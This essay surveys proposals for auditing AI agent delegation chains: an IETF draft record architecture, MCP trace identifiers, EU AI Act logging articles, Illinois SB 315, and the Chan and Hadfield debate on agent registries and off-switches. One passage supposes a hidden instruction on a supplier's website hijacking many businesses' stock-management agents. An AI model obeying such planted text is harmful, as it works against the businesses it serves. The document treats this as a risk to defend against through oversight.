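*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The airline's log shows the sale, but not whether the user's agent passed on the wrong instruction or the booking agency's agent ignored the right one.

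An ordinary log records events such as "payment executed". An audit, as Kühlewind and Birkholz use the word, has to link what the user wanted, who passed the task to whom, what each party had permission to do at the time, and what happened. They propose a type of record for each.

| Record | What it captures | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, approvals and refusals | The user asks for a cheap flight |
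| Delegation | Authority that one party gives another, with its limits | The user's agent lets the booking agent spend up to 200 euros |
| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do | The user approves a higher price, or never does |
| Action | What took effect, as the receiving service saw it | The airline sells a business-class ticket |

The hypothetical 200-euro limit shows how an auditor would use the records. If the delegation record contains the limit and no later record raises it, the fault lies further down the chain. If the limit is missing from the delegation record, the user's agent probably left it out.

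Each party writes its own records, and a shared trace number links them. MCP already carries trace numbers that partly serve this purpose. Kühlewind and Birkholz would add information about who is acting, on whose behalf and with what permission, either in the headers of a web request or inside an access token. Remote MCP calls are web requests and often carry such tokens, so they could carry this information without a new MCP field. Hosts and servers would still have to support it.

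The design assumes that the agent may be at fault. For strong evidence, it requires an independent service to collect the records and the companies at the other end to confirm them. It also allows each agent's operator to store the records instead, which takes fewer resources but requires more trust in that operator. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the system fails if a service refuses to record what it received, or if all the operators collude. They also leave real-time enforcement out of scope, so an overseer could use the records to prove that a payment was improper but not to stop it.

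Flanagan objects to shared identifiers because a trace that follows a task across companies also follows the person who started it. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service where nobody needs to match them, and encrypting the shared identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. These measures reduce the risk but make the choice of auditor more important. The proposal at least avoids the secrecy that the IETF objected to in wiretapping, because all parties would know they were keeping records.

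### What the AUDIT session could decide

According to the IETF's agenda, speakers in San Francisco presented three uses: helping end users, controlling how companies' agents set up cloud services, and auditing the audio and text that agents work with. The chairs barred presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour to debate the charter, the document that would define a working group's task.

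As Kühlewind's request describes it, the group would produce an overall architecture, common formats for records and a way to pass audit information between companies. It would build on OAuth, HTTP and the IETF's existing work on attestation and transparency logs. Thomas Fossati raised an early objection to the attestation and transparency log work in a May mailing-list exchange, IETF's *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), saying he saw "quite a lot of overlap" with existing groups.

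The people in the room in San Francisco could not adopt a standard, whatever they answered. The steering group has to approve a charter before a working group exists, and the working group then has to agree on the formats. The architecture is a personal draft with no official standing.

Agreement can stall at this stage, as it did in July 2026, when 368 people attended a discussion about a possible working group on communication between agents. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* record strong support for solving the problem at the IETF and for forming a group, but attendees did not support the scope as written and were split on what the group should produce. Auditing involves more parties with conflicting interests, including the companies that auditors would examine, so the charter for an auditing group may be harder to settle.

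The IETF also faces a more basic limit. In the same minutes, the chairs explained that a new group could refer to MCP and A2A and coordinate with them but could not direct them. An IETF audit format would therefore be used with MCP only if MCP's maintainers adopted it or enough developers added it themselves. The IETF and the AAIF do have at least one link, since Dingle's employer, Microsoft, has a seat on both of the AAIF's governing bodies.

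### Work on identity, and standards from governments

Other IETF groups are working on parts that an audit would need. At the San Francisco meeting, the OAuth group met with WIMSE, which deals with the identity of running programs. Flanagan reports that they discussed a confusion in OAuth between a piece of software and one running copy of it. If an agent starts a sub-agent, a service may need to know which copy is calling, or only that the call has permission. Permission is usually enough for a shop selling a cheap item, but an auditor tracing a fault needs to know which copy made the call.

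Web Bot Auth, another group, is developing signatures that let automated programs prove their identity to websites. When the idea came up in July 2025, 120 people agreed in a poll that the IETF was the right place for the work, and one disagreed (IETF, 2025). *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a separate group whose work lets publishers state how AI systems may use their content but does not check whether anyone complies. It is easier to agree on identifying a program or recording a preference than on giving someone power over what the program does.

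Governments also take part in standards work. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage trusted adoption of agents and keep the United States in the lead technologically. Its early work includes a paper outlining ideas for agents' identity and authorization, and a request for comments on their security. Bucknall and colleagues note that NIST works with the industry's own protocols instead of designing a competing one. NIST can't compel companies to adopt anything, but federal agencies can refuse to buy products that don't meet its recommendations. The government's order on HTTPS changed federal websites in a similar way.

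The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has started to develop standards for agents, and so has the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Governments have votes at the ITU, so a regulator can influence standards there more easily than at the AAIF. But the ITU's standards arm, then called the CCITT, also helped write OSI, and US and European mandates to use it faded once almost everyone had chosen the internet's protocols. A government that ordered companies to use an official agent protocol could fail in the same way. It would have a better chance if it required certain records and let companies produce them with whatever protocol they already use.

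### Logs under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes roughly this approach for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires that these systems be able to automatically record events relevant to spotting risks, monitoring the system after its sale or supervising its operation. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers for the logs they control.

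Suppose an employer uses an agent that reads job applications through one tool server and sends rejections through another. The rejections would very probably count as relevant events. The vendor would have to build the agent so that it can record them, and whichever company controls the logs would have to keep them. But the Act doesn't mention tool calls or prescribe a format, so the vendor decides how much detail each entry contains. An agent that only buys groceries is not normally high-risk, so these articles would not require anyone to log its purchases.

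The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

A different part of the Act covers providers of general-purpose models, the kind on which most agents run. The Commission can demand technical documentation and other information it needs to check compliance. It can also evaluate the models and restrict their sale. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers give it real power over the companies behind MCP, several of which sell such models in Europe, but they don't give it a general record of what the models' users do.

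Illinois took a third approach with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large developers of frontier models to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028.

| Law | Who keeps or supplies records | Who can demand them | Are tool calls covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk systems: automatic logs | National authorities, on a reasoned request | Only where they are relevant events |
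| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems: the logs they control | National authorities, with which deployers must cooperate | Only where they are relevant events |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers: documentation of the model and other information on request | The Commission | There is no general duty to log them |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers: evidence for an annual audit | An independent auditor | The duty falls on developers, not on companies that only deploy agents |

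Older laws may apply to some agents before the AI Act does. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite SOX, an American law on companies' financial reporting, and PSD2, the European directive on payment services. Both call for transactions to be attributable, authorised and auditable. A company still has these duties when an agent makes the payment. An ordinary log entry such as "payment executed" may not satisfy them, because it doesn't show who approved the payment. Banks therefore have a practical reason to want better records from agents, whatever happens to the AI Act's timetable.

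These laws place duties on companies that build or use agents, not on MCP's maintainers. Those companies can ask for a protocol that makes compliance cheaper, which may work better than an order to the maintainers. Bloomberg already helps lead MCP's working group on interceptors, and large customers have pushed the protocol towards stronger authorization. A legal duty that costs such companies money would give them a reason to push for audit records too.

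### Should governments build the infrastructure?

Governments could go further and provide some of the infrastructure themselves. Chan, who led the earlier proposals for agent infrastructure, argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that they mostly shouldn't. Chan asks in each case whether a private company would profit from building it. People prefer agents they can control, so developers have reason to offer spending limits and undo buttons. Websites want to keep out malicious agents and admit paying customers, so they have reason to adopt identification methods. Snap's gateway and MoonPay's logs fit this prediction, because both companies installed them without being ordered to.

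Chan finds that the market gives companies the least incentive to address dangers that affect everyone at once. Suppose many businesses use one company's agent to manage their stock, and an attacker hides an instruction on a supplier's website that hijacks the agent at all of them. Few customers would choose an agent because it lowered that shared risk. Pooling anonymous data from many companies might let someone notice the pattern, or a "circuit breaker" could suspend agents in an emergency, but competitors may not share enough information to build either.

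Even here, Chan thinks governments should monitor the situation before doing much more. Governments may lack the skill to build such systems, and people may avoid a government's version for fear of surveillance. For now, governments are clearly needed only to provide access to official identity records, so that a business's agent can prove whom it represents.

Chan's own examples give some reason to act earlier. American regulators standardised circuit breakers for stock exchanges after the crash of 1987, and the United States created a council to monitor financial stability after the crisis of 2008. In both cases, the public was harmed before it was clear that private arrangements were not enough. An agency can hardly monitor AI agents if nobody has to keep records it can use, so even Chan's cautious plan seems to require some reporting.

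*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that governments should require agents to register. The argument starts with what you need to sue someone: a name, a court with authority over them and an address for serving legal papers. A company has to register before it can do business, so its customers can find all three without tracking down the shareholders.

An AI agent can do business with people who don't know who is responsible for it. Hadfield borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an agent gets 100,000 dollars and an instruction to turn it into a million by selling goods online. The agent might sign contracts with suppliers, hire people and set prices for months while its user does nothing. A supplier it hasn't paid may not know who that user is. Registration would link the agent to a person or company responsible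 for it. If lawmakers let agents own property and be sued in their own right, as companies can, a public register would also have to show what each agent owns.

Hadfield thinks private registries can't fully replace this because they bind only their members. Two companies can agree by contract to accept each other's agents, but someone whose house an agent damages or whose designs it copies is not a party to that contract.

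Under Hadfield's proposal, anyone doing business with an agent would have to check its registration, as employers have to check whether a new employee may work in the country, so enforcement would not rely on the state to find unregistered agents. A supplier's tool server, for example, might check the register before accepting an order and refuse the order if the agent was not listed. The register would then work as an off-switch, because cancelling an agent's registration would quickly cut off most of its income.

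That is fully a chokepoint, and it carries the risk of mistaken or political suspensions that opponents describe. Small sellers would also bear the cost of the checks. An agent that sends threats or breaks into computers has no business partner who would be required to check anything.

The two proposals are closer than they look. Chan's test is whether private incentives fail, and they fail most clearly for people outside the transaction, the same people Hadfield says private registries can't protect. Deployers will pay for logs that protect themselves, but few will pay to make their agents easier for strangers to sue. Chan's own reasoning therefore supports a legal duty, though not government-written software. The proposals also overlap because Hadfield's register would first need the access to official identity records that Chan recommends.

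A reasonable start would be to require registration only for transactions where a mistake is expensive and someone already checks identities, such as opening a bank account or signing a large supply contract. Grocery orders could be exempt. This would leave many agents unregistered, but it would test whether checks and appeals work before anyone's livelihood depended on them.

A financial regulator could find out how much authority over the protocol it needs by requiring a group of banks and retailers to keep linked records of their agents' payments for a year, in any format. It could then ask auditors to trace a few hundred payments from the customer's request to the final transfer. If the auditors could trace nearly all of them, ordinary legal duties on deployers would be enough, without compelling MCP's maintainers to do anything. If the auditors often lost track of payments between companies,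 the regulator would have good grounds to require a common format. The maintainers' response to that requirement would show whether customers' demand is enough to change MCP or whether outsiders need a vote on it.
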